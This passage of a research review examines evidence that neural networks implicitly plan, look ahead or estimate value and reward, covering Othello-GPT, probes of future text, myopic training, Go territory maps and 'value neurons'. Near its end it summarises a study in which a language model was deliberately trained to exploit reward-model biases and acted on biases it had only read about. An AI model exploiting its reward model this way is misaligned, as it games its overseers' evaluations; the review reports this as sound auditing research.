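### Why random games give no reason to plan

The training loss for each move is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the move played. Suppose there are eight legal moves, all equally likely in the training games. If the network gives them probabilities q₁ to q₈, its average loss is

−(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q₈) / 8

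The average loss is lowest when every probability is 1/8, where it equals ln 8, or about 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No network can go below this average, even with a perfect model of Othello.

Now suppose that one of the eight moves wins the game and the other seven lose it. A network that could tell them apart might give the winning move a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14. Its average loss would be

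(ln 2 + 7 ln 14) / 8 ≈ 2.40

The network would have a higher loss than one that could not tell the moves apart. Learning the rules, by contrast, lowers the loss. A network that could only narrow the eight legal moves down to sixteen squares could get its loss no lower than ln 16, or about 2.77 nats. Identifying which eight are legal lowers that by 0.69 nats, but also identifying the winning move gives no further reduction.

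Looking ahead does not help either, because a player who moves at random ignores what will happen next. The board contains everything that affects which moves are legal, so it contains everything that would help to predict the next move. Training on random games therefore rewards a network for tracking the board, but not for estimating who will win or considering later moves.

The argument depends on the moves being equally likely. Nanda's group and Cao's group both describe them as uniformly random, and the neurons that Lin and colleagues studied fit that description. In the last layer, pattern-detecting neurons make the legal move associated with their pattern less probable, which Lin's group tentatively explains as a way of evening out the probabilities. *Emergent World Representations* could suggest otherwise, because it states that the synthetic games come from "uniformly sampling leaves"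 of the game tree. Taken literally, this would make every complete game equally likely, so a move's probability would depend on how many games could follow it. If 300 games could follow one of two legal moves and 100 the other, their probabilities would be 75% and 25%. Predicting them would then require a kind of look-ahead, though not toward winning.

Othello-GPT could still represent something resembling value, even though its training gives it no reason to estimate value. A linear probe can recover the owner of every square, so subtracting the opponent's total from the mover's should give roughly the mover's lead in discs. That difference is also a weighted sum of activations, so a single linear probe could be trained to recover it. The probe's success would not be evidence of a value function, because winning was irrelevant to the network's training.

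### The version trained on real games

Players trying to win do not choose moves at random, so knowing which moves are good should help a network predict theirs. Suppose an expert plays the best of eight moves 65% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A network that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of about 1.33 nats, which is 0.75 less than the ln 8 it would have if it gave all eight moves equal probability. Learning something about good play could therefore have lowered the loss of the championship version of Othello-GPT.

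The model may not have needed a value function for this. A rule such as "experts take a corner when they can" also improves prediction, without any estimate of who will win.

The only evidence about strategy from Kenneth Li's group comes from maps of how much each square matters to a prediction. To make them, the researchers changed one square of the internal board at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the network's top move. In the synthetic version, almost all the important squares were those that made the move legal, while in the championship version many other squares mattered too. The researchers interpret this as a sign that expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board. The maps suggest that the championship version uses the board for more than legality, but it could produce the same pattern by imitating habits of human play, without estimating the result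 or considering later moves.

Other studies of this version test whether its moves are legal. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, tested it on 1,000 games of random legal moves, which were very different from its training games. It predicted a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. The researchers used the attention weights in the last layer to estimate which earlier moves each move depended on. For example, Black's second move may be possible only because the first flipped a disc. The network was more likely to predict a legal move when these dependencies were clearer. The dependencies link the present move to past ones, so they are not evidence of a plan.

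Work by Vafa and others, described by Cao and colleagues, found a more basic weakness in the championship version. Two different openings can lead to the same board, but this version sometimes predicts a move after one opening that it rejects after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. A network that doesn't reliably treat the same board as the same state is a poor candidate for planning over future boards. The synthetic version did treat the same board as the same state.

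*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) comes closest to a finding about strategy. It reports features for "tile stability" in an Othello-playing transformer. Good players value stability because a disc the opponent can never flip, such as one in a corner, is a lasting gain. But stability is also a fact about the board that affects which discs will change colour, so decoding it does not show that the network estimates who will win.

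None of these studies of the championship version tested whether it represents the expected result of the game or a move beyond the one it is about to predict, and none measured how well it plays. There is therefore no evidence from this version for or against an implicit value function or look-ahead.

The internal board is also less accurate in the championship version, where the best probes were wrong on 9.4% of squares. This may be because a network trained to play well, or to predict good moves, does not need the whole board. If taking an available corner is clearly best, the colours of discs on the far side make no difference. A perfect player could in principle ignore every detail that never affects the best move, so a network that plays better could have a poorer world model. A table of solved endgames, for example, gives the right move without describing the position's features.

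The difference in training data is at least as good an explanation. The synthetic dataset had 20 million games, more than a hundred times as many as the championship dataset. A small set of random games doesn't reliably produce legal moves either. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on 200,000 random games made illegal predictions 13.6% of the time, while one trained on a little over 110,000 real games did so 5.6% of the time. Each was tested on the kind of games it was trained on. Training a network on 20 million games between strong Othello programs would separate the two explanations. If its internal board remained inaccurate while its moves became strong, the network would probably be leaving out details that don't matter to good play. Researchers could then probe the same network for the final result and for later moves, with a network trained on 20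 million random games as the control.

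## Reading later text from a language model's present activations

In pre-training, a language model learns to output only the next token, so any information its activations contain about later tokens is implicit. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read this information. After the words "Madison Square Garden is located in", the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B predicts "New", then "York", then "City". *Future Lens* tried to recover the next token and the three after it from one layer's activations at the word "in".

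They used two kinds of linear probe. One mapped the activations directly to a token. The other mapped them to the final-layer activations at a later position, which the model's output head then turned into a token. The researchers also transplanted the activations into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated text, to see whether that run would continue with "New York City". They got their best results when the second text was a "soft prompt", ten artificial tokens optimised for this purpose.

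With the soft prompt, the second run matched GPT-J's original prediction for the token after next in more than 48% of cases. A bigram model, which predicts a token from a single earlier one, matched it in 20.1%. The method worked best on activations from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

The experiment made the task easier in two ways. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". The linear probes did not receive these tokens, and at the layer where the soft prompt did best, they were right about 25% of the time, not far above the bigram model.

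### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why present activations might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. In the example above, identifying the city helps to predict "New" and also makes "York" easier to read from the activations.

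Training can encourage pre-caching because later positions use earlier activations through attention. Let Lⱼ be the prediction error at position j and θᵢ the network's weights as used at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j > i change the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues train without these terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic network can still use activations from earlier positions, but training has not shaped them for that use. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

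They first designed a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to output x. If the switch is on, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can compute one at each position and store it for later. The ordinary network did this, and a probe found sin(10x) in its first layer at the position where x appeared, before the value was needed. It learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored values were never needed.

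| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of sines, switch on 30% of the time | Scaled error (1.26 for always answering 0) | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Multiplying 4-digit by 8-digit numbers | Exact answers | 99% | 26% |
| Multiplying 5-digit numbers, padded with zeros to ten digits | Exact answers | 99% | 5% |
| Predicting ordinary text | Loss | 3.28 | 3.40 |

The last three rows are for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture. In the third task, padding the input with extra zeros adds no information but gives the network more positions at which to compute. Padding improved the ordinary network's results, while the myopic network did better without it, at 39%. Wu and colleagues suggest that only ordinary training favors useful computation while the network reads the zeros.

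On ordinary text, the myopia gap was only 0.12. A network that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in language models of this size. They also retrained eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. These models started from ordinary pre-trained weights, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model adapted to myopic training. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, too short to test whether a model prepares for a later paragraph.

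A model that stores a sine for later use is pre-caching but not planning, because the sine is not a future action. Even myopic training could favour representing the word that will end a line of verse, if that word affects how the line begins and so helps to predict the next token.

### The coming paragraph

Probes can read exact tokens from a model's present activations only a short distance ahead. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes on general text became less accurate with each step ahead. At eight tokens ahead, their results overlapped with a baseline that used only token frequencies, in all three models tested. Probes might still be able to read the subject of a passage from further away than its exact words.

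In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the whole next paragraph. They collected up to a million texts written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and took the model's activations at the blank line between paragraphs. One method inserted these activations into a copy of the model that had no other context and let it write. The other used a linear map to turn the activations into a vector that a separate system, SONAR, could decode into text.

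For comparison, the researchers gave the model an empty context, the first few tokens of the real paragraph, or all the preceding text. They measured similarity to the real paragraph with an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, and had GPT-4o-mini rate subject and detail.

| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Similarity | Related subject or closer | At least moderate match in detail |
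|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Activations inserted into a copy of the model | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First ten tokens of the paragraph | – | 51% | – |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The activations thus give about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens would. The linear map recovers the subject better, and inserting the activations recovers details better.

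Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole answer from the activations just after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the answer's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but its details overlapped at least minimally in only 24%. The prompts usually gave a title and a list of topics, so part of the match in subject could come directly from the prompt.

A smaller experiment tested when the next topic becomes readable from the activations. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and inserted activations from tokens around the break into a copy of the model with no context. The copy's output had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 with activations from before the break, 0.48 with those at the break and 0.65 with those after it. This suggests that the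 model does not encode the next topic at every token. If the prompt names both topics, it doesn't have to, because attention can retrieve the second one when the new paragraph starts.

Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning when information about text it has not yet written can be decoded from its activations. This is a weaker criterion than look-ahead, which also requires that information to affect the model's present choice.

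### Properties of a whole answer

Some properties of an answer appear only once the model has written much of it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small probes to predict such properties from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These included the length of the answer, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal a story would introduce, and the option the model would choose after giving an explanation. Other probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, which is closer to an estimate of success than to a plan.

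The main tests used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones in the tuned versions and less strongly in the base versions. Probes for the animal and the chosen option did better than chance in both versions, even on a different dataset from the one used to train them. Within a model family, the probes worked better on larger models. The animal was easiest to predict at the beginning of a story and just before the model named it.

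Dong and colleagues count any such prediction that is better than trivial as "response planning". But the prompt alone can make the response predictable. One of their questions says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and its options include "populated areas", a desert and a roadblock. Anyone who reads the question can guess which option the model will choose after its explanation. Similarly, a hard mathematical problem needs more steps, whether or not the model has planned them.

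*LARFT* (2026), which is about training models to follow length instructions, also tries to predict an answer's length from the activations at its first token. It interprets a high correlation as a sign that the model has settled on a length in advance. But if the prompt asks for 200 words, the activations could predict the length simply by representing that number.

### What another reader could predict

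If a prompt asks for an essay about whales, any reader can predict that the third paragraph will mention whales. A probe that makes this prediction may rely only on the model's representation of the prompt. The right baseline for the probe is a separate model trained on the same examples to predict the same thing from the same text.

The activations are computed from the text so far, so a reader with a copy of the model could in principle predict everything a probe can. If a probe predicts later text better than a separate reader does, the model has made something accessible that this reader could not easily work out from the text so far. If the reader does equally well, the model may still have a plan, but the probe's success is not evidence for it.

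*Future Lens*, *PARASCOPES* and Dong's study all lack this control. The bigram model in *Future Lens* uses a single token, while GPT-J's activations could draw on more than 500 tokens of earlier text on average. In *PARASCOPES*, the weaker comparisons leave out the earlier text. The one that includes it uses the same model and does much better than either decoding method. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and, for length, with the models' own estimates, which were poor. Because those estimates test how well a model can report the length of its answer, they don't show how well a trained reader could predict that length from the prompt.

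Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, did include a separate reader. They had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, always from the prompt "Write a long story", so the prompt could not reveal how the stories would differ. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, or as more than one of these. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events.

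The separate reader was an embedding model given the story up to the same character, with a linear probe trained on its output. The table shows each method's average precision in predicting the next event's labels, where 1 is perfect. The constant guess uses only how common each label is.

| Story model | Constant guess | Better of two text readers | Activations | Events ahead where activations beat the constant guess |
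|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 1–5 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 1–9 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 1–4 and 6 |

The activations had a significant advantage over both text readers only for the next event. Events were only 344 characters apart on average, so this advantage may concern developments a few sentences away. Without the comparison to the text readers, the last column would suggest that every model looks at least four events ahead.

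Even that advantage depends on the choice of reader. The embedding model was not built to forecast stories, and a language model fine-tuned on the same texts might do better, so Jung and colleagues limit their claim to the readers they tested. Other researchers have tested whether a model uses such information by altering planned words and observing what the model writes.

Similar controls have weakened claims about probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations did not outperform every predictor based on the visible text.

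Search would require a model to represent continuations it rejects as well as the one it chooses. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for rejected continuations in artificial worlds described in text, where a model had to choose among several paths. On 293 pairs of worlds, a probe for the unchosen path had a paired accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that received only the text and the model's choice.

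A follow-up showed that a probe could also succeed by elimination, because identifying the chosen path can be enough to identify the unchosen one. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice and rejected two paths, but the rejected path that continued was different in each world. The activations representing the two rejected paths were identical in both worlds, so a probe that used only these and the choice could be right at most half the time. A probe that could also use other activations from just before the answer was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Sion does not conclude that the model fails to represent which rejected path continues, since a different probe might find such a representation.

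## Estimates of success and of reward inside networks not trained to report them

The Sokoban network has a trained value output, so value-like activations inside it are weak evidence of an implicit value function. A Go network without such an output provides better evidence. In 2017 and 2018, the programmer lightvector, who later developed the Go engine KataGo, trained networks to predict the next move in records of human games. One of them formed a rough map of territory.

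### Territory in a network that predicts Go moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adding up the points each player controls gives the score, so a map of who will control each point is close to a forecast of the result.

These networks are convolutional, so information spreads only a short distance in each layer. lightvector added 16 channels, each a grid of one number per board point, to let the whole position influence every move. The network summarises each channel over the whole board, for example by its average and maximum, and passes the summaries to the policy head. Training determined what the channels contained. When lightvector displayed them as heatmaps, most made sense to a Go player. One highlighted ko fights, in which the players contest a single point by capturing back and forth. Another was active in regions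 the player to move controlled, and a third in regions the opponent controlled.

The difference between the averages of those last two channels would give a rough measure of who is ahead. lightvector guesses that the network uses them to choose between risky and safe moves, which would help it predict the moves of players who take more risks when losing.

In a later network, a channel marked territory and also showed that a group of white stones in one corner was dead, meaning White could not save it from capture. The stones were still on the board, so the channel contained more than the positions of each side's stones.

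This evidence is lightvector's own informal reading of a few heatmaps. lightvector did not report how often the map matched the final territory, or compare it with a simple rule such as giving each empty point to the owner of the nearest stone. Removing the pooled channels made the network's predictions worse by about 0.04 nats early in training, but those channels included detectors for ko fights and other features as well as the two territory channels. A more specific test would change only the averages of the two territory channels and check whether the network began to predict safer or riskier moves.

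Predicting human moves also does not teach a network everything that matters to winning. lightvector's networks did not learn to tell whether a ladder, a long forced chase, would succeed, and they sometimes chose the wrong move even when their input included the answer. lightvector suspects that strong players seldom start a ladder that fails, so game records contain few examples of failed ladders. An estimate of success learned from such records might be unreliable in positions that good players avoid.

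By January 2019, as lightvector wrote in *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, a newer network was learning to predict the owner of each point directly, so its territory map was no longer implicit.

### The value of a partial answer

A language model that solves mathematical problems can also have a value function. Suppose it has written half a solution, and 7 out of 10 of its possible continuations end in the correct answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of the half-written solution is 0.7. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for this quantity in models with up to 14 billion parameters. They were partly motivated by the equation that links the log probabilities of a soft-optimal policy to its values, though they treat it as a source of intuition rather than a proof.

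Most of their experiments used versions of Qwen-2.5 trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training rewarded correct answers but never required the models to state their chance of success.

The researchers trained a small network with one hidden layer to read the value from the activations of a single layer. They used temporal-difference error, the gap between successive estimates. If V is the probe's reading and γ is a discount factor just below 1, the errors are

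δ = γV(text after the next token) − V(text before it)

δ = r − V(complete answer)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reading rises from 0.5 to 0.6 with the last token and the answer is correct. The errors are then about 0.1 and 0.4. Training makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe trained directly on the final result could rely on fixed features of the question, whereas this one has to give consistent readings as the answer develops.

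But minimising these squared differences exactly as written would not give the true values. Suppose half of all answers begin with a good step and always succeed, while the other half begin with a bad step and always fail. The true values are 0.5 at the start, 1 after the good step and 0 after the bad one. The sum of squared differences is smallest when the readings are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because it penalises sudden changes even when they are correct. Standard temporal-difference learning avoids this by holding the later estimate fixed while it adjusts the earlier one. The readings are still in the right order in this example, and the paper's main measure depends only on order.

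That measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher reading for a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer correctly than for a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. A probe no better than chance scores 0.5. The researchers took the reading at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Each input is one of the numbers in the residual stream at a given layer, which the paper calls a "neuron". The AUC hardly changed even when less than 1% of the neurons remained, and they call the remaining ones "value neurons". The same pattern appeared in Llama and Phi models, and on coding and instruction-following tests.

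Pruning shows that a probe needs few of these coordinates, but the others may hold the same information, and later layers may read it from elsewhere. If a few coordinates have much larger activations than the rest, they could also dominate the probe's input, so removing the others would make little difference whatever they encoded.

The readings are only moderately accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations and 0.52 for the model's own stated confidence. Question length, which can be measured without access to the model, scored 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length did better than value neurons on both sets of questions, scoring 0.77 against 0.71 on mathematics. The comparison also somewhat favoured the value neurons, because their score came from the degree of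 pruning that worked best.

At the end of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. The probe can use the whole solution at that point, so it should score higher on any network that can recognise a good solution.

### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, depends on these neurons by setting the top 1% in one layer to zero. The model normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of mathematical questions. Its accuracy fell to 37.0% when they did this in layer 2, 13.6% in layer 3, 29.4% in layer 4 and 1.2% in layer 5. The average drop was 54.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they zeroed the same number of random neurons.

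Two of the other comparisons are more informative than random removal. The researchers trained a second probe to predict the next token instead of the reward, and removed the top 1% of neurons it ranked, which raised accuracy by 1.2 points. They also removed neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding the important parts of a network, which lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average and by 27 points in layer 3. The value neurons therefore affect the model's accuracy far more than most other neurons do.

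That does not make them a value function. A student who could no longer judge the chance of success might waste time on hopeless approaches, but could still do arithmetic. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the ablation destroyed much more than an estimate of success. Removing any component that many later computations rely on would have a similar effect.

The researchers looked for a more specific effect by comparing reasoning with factual recall. They ablated value neurons in layer 2, where ablation had hurt MATH500 performance the least.

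| Test | What it requires | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specific to reward. But a factual question can also be answered correctly or incorrectly, so it has a value in the same sense as a mathematical one. A value function should therefore be relevant to both kinds of task, yet the results differ between them.

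General damage to the network could also explain much of the difference in the table, because an answer with more steps has more chances to fail. Suppose the ablation makes the model fail at 5% of the steps it would otherwise have got right. A solution with 14 such steps would then succeed only 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, as often as before, which would lower accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to about 37%. A factual answer that takes one step would succeed 95% as often. A better comparison would use factual and mathematical questions that need answers of similar length.

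Xu's group describes the ablations as preliminary when presenting them and names two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons overlap with coordinates whose activations are very large. Such coordinates can be essential to a transformer for reasons unrelated to reward, and zeroing a very large activation is also a bigger change than zeroing a small one.

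Further controls partly address the second problem. In layer 2, Xu's group removed four groups of coordinates that earlier work had linked to unusually large or influential activations and weights. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. They did not repeat these controls in layers 3 to 5, where the value neurons had their largest effects. In the abstract and conclusion, they nevertheless claim more than the experiments support, citing "causal evidence" and interventions that "confirm" a specific tie to reward. They also credit Nell Watson with an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the interventions, but they do not give its results.

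The paper offers some evidence that these neurons existed before reinforcement learning. The researchers trained separate probes on the original Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models derived from it. At the strictest level of pruning, the original shared roughly 44% of its selected neurons with each derived model, compared with about 1% expected by chance. If these neurons do carry an estimate of success, pre-training probably supplied part of it. But coordinates with large activations might also keep their positions during further training, so the same confound could explain the overlap.

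### Changes in expected success

Changes in a value function's estimate can also help identify important steps. If the estimated chance of a correct answer rises from 30% to 80% after one paragraph, that paragraph probably contains an important step. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine neurons respond to differences between expected and actual reward, and Xu's group uses the name "dopamine neurons" for parts of a language model that track changes in estimated value. The group uses the name as an analogy for what these parts do and does not claim a biological correspondence.

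To measure changes in the model's chance of success, they stopped it at each paragraph break, had it finish the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. They then trained a second probe to predict the change from one break to the next, using only paragraphs that shifted the estimated chance by more than 0.3. This probe also needed only a small fraction of the neurons.

The correlation between predicted and measured changes was weak. Averaged over the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.281 with a cut-off of 0.3, the best of the four tried, and 0.152 with a cut-off of 0.1. The probe is therefore better at distinguishing major advances from major mistakes than at tracking an answer's ordinary progress.

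The paper also graphs the activation of a single neuron in layer 5, which rises when the model finds a key step and falls when it makes an error. These are selected examples, and a neuron that responds to phrases introducing an important result could look the same. Another weakness is that the researchers rescaled each neuron by its average and spread over the whole answer before training the probe. The rescaled reading for one paragraph therefore depends partly on later paragraphs, which the model could not have used when writing that paragraph.

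Xu and colleagues tried to show that the two groups of neurons are linked by removing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. The dopamine neuron's peaks and troughs moved, while removing 20% of neurons at random had little effect. But in the smaller model, removing 1% of value neurons had ruined its performance on mathematics. An ablation twenty times as large would probably change the behavior of many later neurons, even those unrelated to reward.

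The dopamine probe improved a search in which a program generated four candidates for the next step at each paragraph break and kept the one with the highest predicted improvement. Average accuracy on MATH500 over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. Accuracy was 63.5% when the program used the log ratio between a trained model's probabilities and those of its base model, the kind of calculated reward that DPO relies on. A reward derived from output probabilities can therefore be a worse guide to progress than a reading of the activations. Because an external program chose between the candidates, the result does not show that a language model uses the signal when it writes on its own.

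Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They analysed its residual stream with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some features closely matched temporal-difference errors, although Llama was trained only to predict the next token. Interventions on these features indicated that they contributed to the model's computation of both temporal-difference errors and Q-values.

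This is better causal evidence than a general loss of accuracy would be, because the interventions affected the quantities that the features were supposed to help compute. However, the rewards belonged to problems described in the prompt, and a model could work out the value of an option in such a problem without estimating its own chance of success.

### Hidden states as a critic

Reinforcement learning provides a practical test of how well activations predict reward. Training changes a model in proportion to the advantage of an answer, which is its reward minus a baseline. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.1 when the baseline is 0.9, so the model changes little, compared with 0.8 when the baseline is 0.2. The value of the prompt under the current policy is close to the best baseline because it removes much of the random variation in the updates.

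A common way to estimate this value is to have the model answer the same prompt several times and average the rewards, but that leaves room for fewer different prompts in each round of training. Another is to train a separate critic, often as large as the language model itself. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, instead used a linear probe on the language model's own activations. The probe learns to predict the average reward for a prompt from the activations on the prompt and the generated reasoning, along with the entropy of the model's token predictions.

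An accurate baseline can still bias training if it depends on the answer it is used to judge. Choi's group therefore has the model write two answers to every prompt and computes the baseline for each from the activations of the other. In a test on mathematics, a version that wrote one answer and computed the baseline from that same answer averaged 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

The method also scored higher than DAPO, a leading alternative that averages rewards over eight answers to each prompt. On average across 17 benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 58.1 with the method and 56.8 with DAPO, and a model with 7 billion scored 49.9 with the method and 48.0 with DAPO.

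A comparison with separate critics matters more for the question of implicit value. The critics were as large as the language models and learned from the same answers and rewards, so they are a strong version of the separate reader that most studies of future text lacked. Across mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, the linear probe was competitive with the critics and often more accurate. One of the language models tested was GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than any in Xu's study. Because the probe is linear, the language model must already do much of the computation needed to predict success.

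The comparison slightly favored the probe, which could use a generated answer, while the critic in that experiment received only the prompt. Some of the probe's information also came from the entropy of the output probabilities, which anyone can calculate without looking inside the network. Under Li and colleagues' emergence condition, only the information the activations add to those probabilities is evidence of an implicit estimate.

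Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the average reward over eight new answers, and found that the probe stayed accurate as training changed the policy. Because they also retrained the probe throughout, this shows that information about success remained easy to read at each stage, but not that one fixed internal quantity tracked the policy as it changed.

### Difficulty, confidence or value

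These probes all predict success, but they could do so by detecting any of at least three quantities. The first is the difficulty of the question, which would be the same for any model. The second is confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right. The third is value under the current policy, which is the model's actual chance of being correct. The three are usually correlated, because on hard questions models tend to do worse and to spread their probability over more answers.

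Question length works as a predictor, which suggests that difficulty explains part of what Xu's probe measures before an answer begins. Difficulty cannot explain everything, since the question stays the same while the probe's readings rise and fall during an answer. Those changes could reflect value or how convincing the text looks so far.

Fine-tuning could separate the three. Researchers would train a probe on the original model and freeze it. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on algebra solutions that all contain the same mistake, so that it confidently gives wrong answers, and another copy on correct solutions. If the original model solves 60% of a set of algebra problems, the frozen probe should give roughly these readings on that set.

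| Model | Problems solved | If the probe reads difficulty | If it reads confidence | If it reads value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained on wrong solutions | 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trained on correct solutions | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Geometry problems, which neither copy practised, would serve as a control. If the models' success rate in geometry stayed the same but the probe's readings changed, fine-tuning would have altered how the activations encode information, and the probe would need recalibrating before anyone could interpret the algebra results.

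The experiments so far have not tested whether a probe trained on one policy still works after the policy changes. Xu's group applied a probe trained on MATH500 to GSM8K, where it reached an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length, but this changed only the questions and kept the same policy. When they compared different policies, they trained a new probe for each, and they expect that probes may need updating after large changes to a policy. A value function inside the network should adjust to such changes by itself, at least if the network keeps using it.

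Even a probe that passed this test might measure expected correctness instead of expected reward. In both studies a correct answer earned the reward, so expected correctness and expected reward were identical. Researchers could separate them by training one copy of a model with rewards for correct answers and another with rewards for short answers, right or wrong. In the second copy, an estimate of reward should be high when a short answer is likely, even if the answer will probably be wrong.

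Testing whether the model uses the estimate to make choices requires giving it a choice. For example, researchers could show it two problems, let it choose which to solve, and raise its internal estimate of success for one of them. If the estimate guides choice, the model should pick that problem more often. Its ability to solve the problem should stay the same, because the intervention is meant to change only the estimate. Shifting the model's activations by the same amount in a random direction should not have this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the value neurons as a next step. Their ablations show that the model solves fewer problems without these neurons, but do not show whether it ever compares two options by expected success.

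### A representation of what earns reward

None of these estimates of success is a reward model. For instance, a language model might encode that a recipe is likely to get a high score without encoding which features of recipes raise scores.

The most direct evidence of this kind comes from a language model built for the purpose. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes training it first on documents about the biases of reward models, and then to exploit some of those biases. For example, if reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the language model would read about this preference and later learn to add chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers found internal features tied to the biases. The language model also acted on biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

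That last result is the most relevant to reward. A model that had only learned separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not be expected to act on a bias it was never trained to exhibit. The tested model's behaviour suggests that it used what it had learned from documents about the scores to choose its actions, which is how a represented reward should work. The features alone would be weaker evidence, since a model trained on many documents about a bias can be expected to represent that bias, just as it represents facts about chemistry.

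The experiment shows that a language model can represent what a reward model scores highly and act on it. But the researchers gave the model written information about the rewards and then reinforced its use, so the experiment leaves open whether models form such a representation from rewards alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model is given no description of the scoring rule, and it may earn high scores through habits without representing the rule.

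Deliberate training may also make a representation unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject. A model trained on many documents about reward-model biases might carry similar traces. The same tools might not detect information about its rewards that a model picked up gradually, over many different tasks.

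## Intervening on Leela's chess and Go networks

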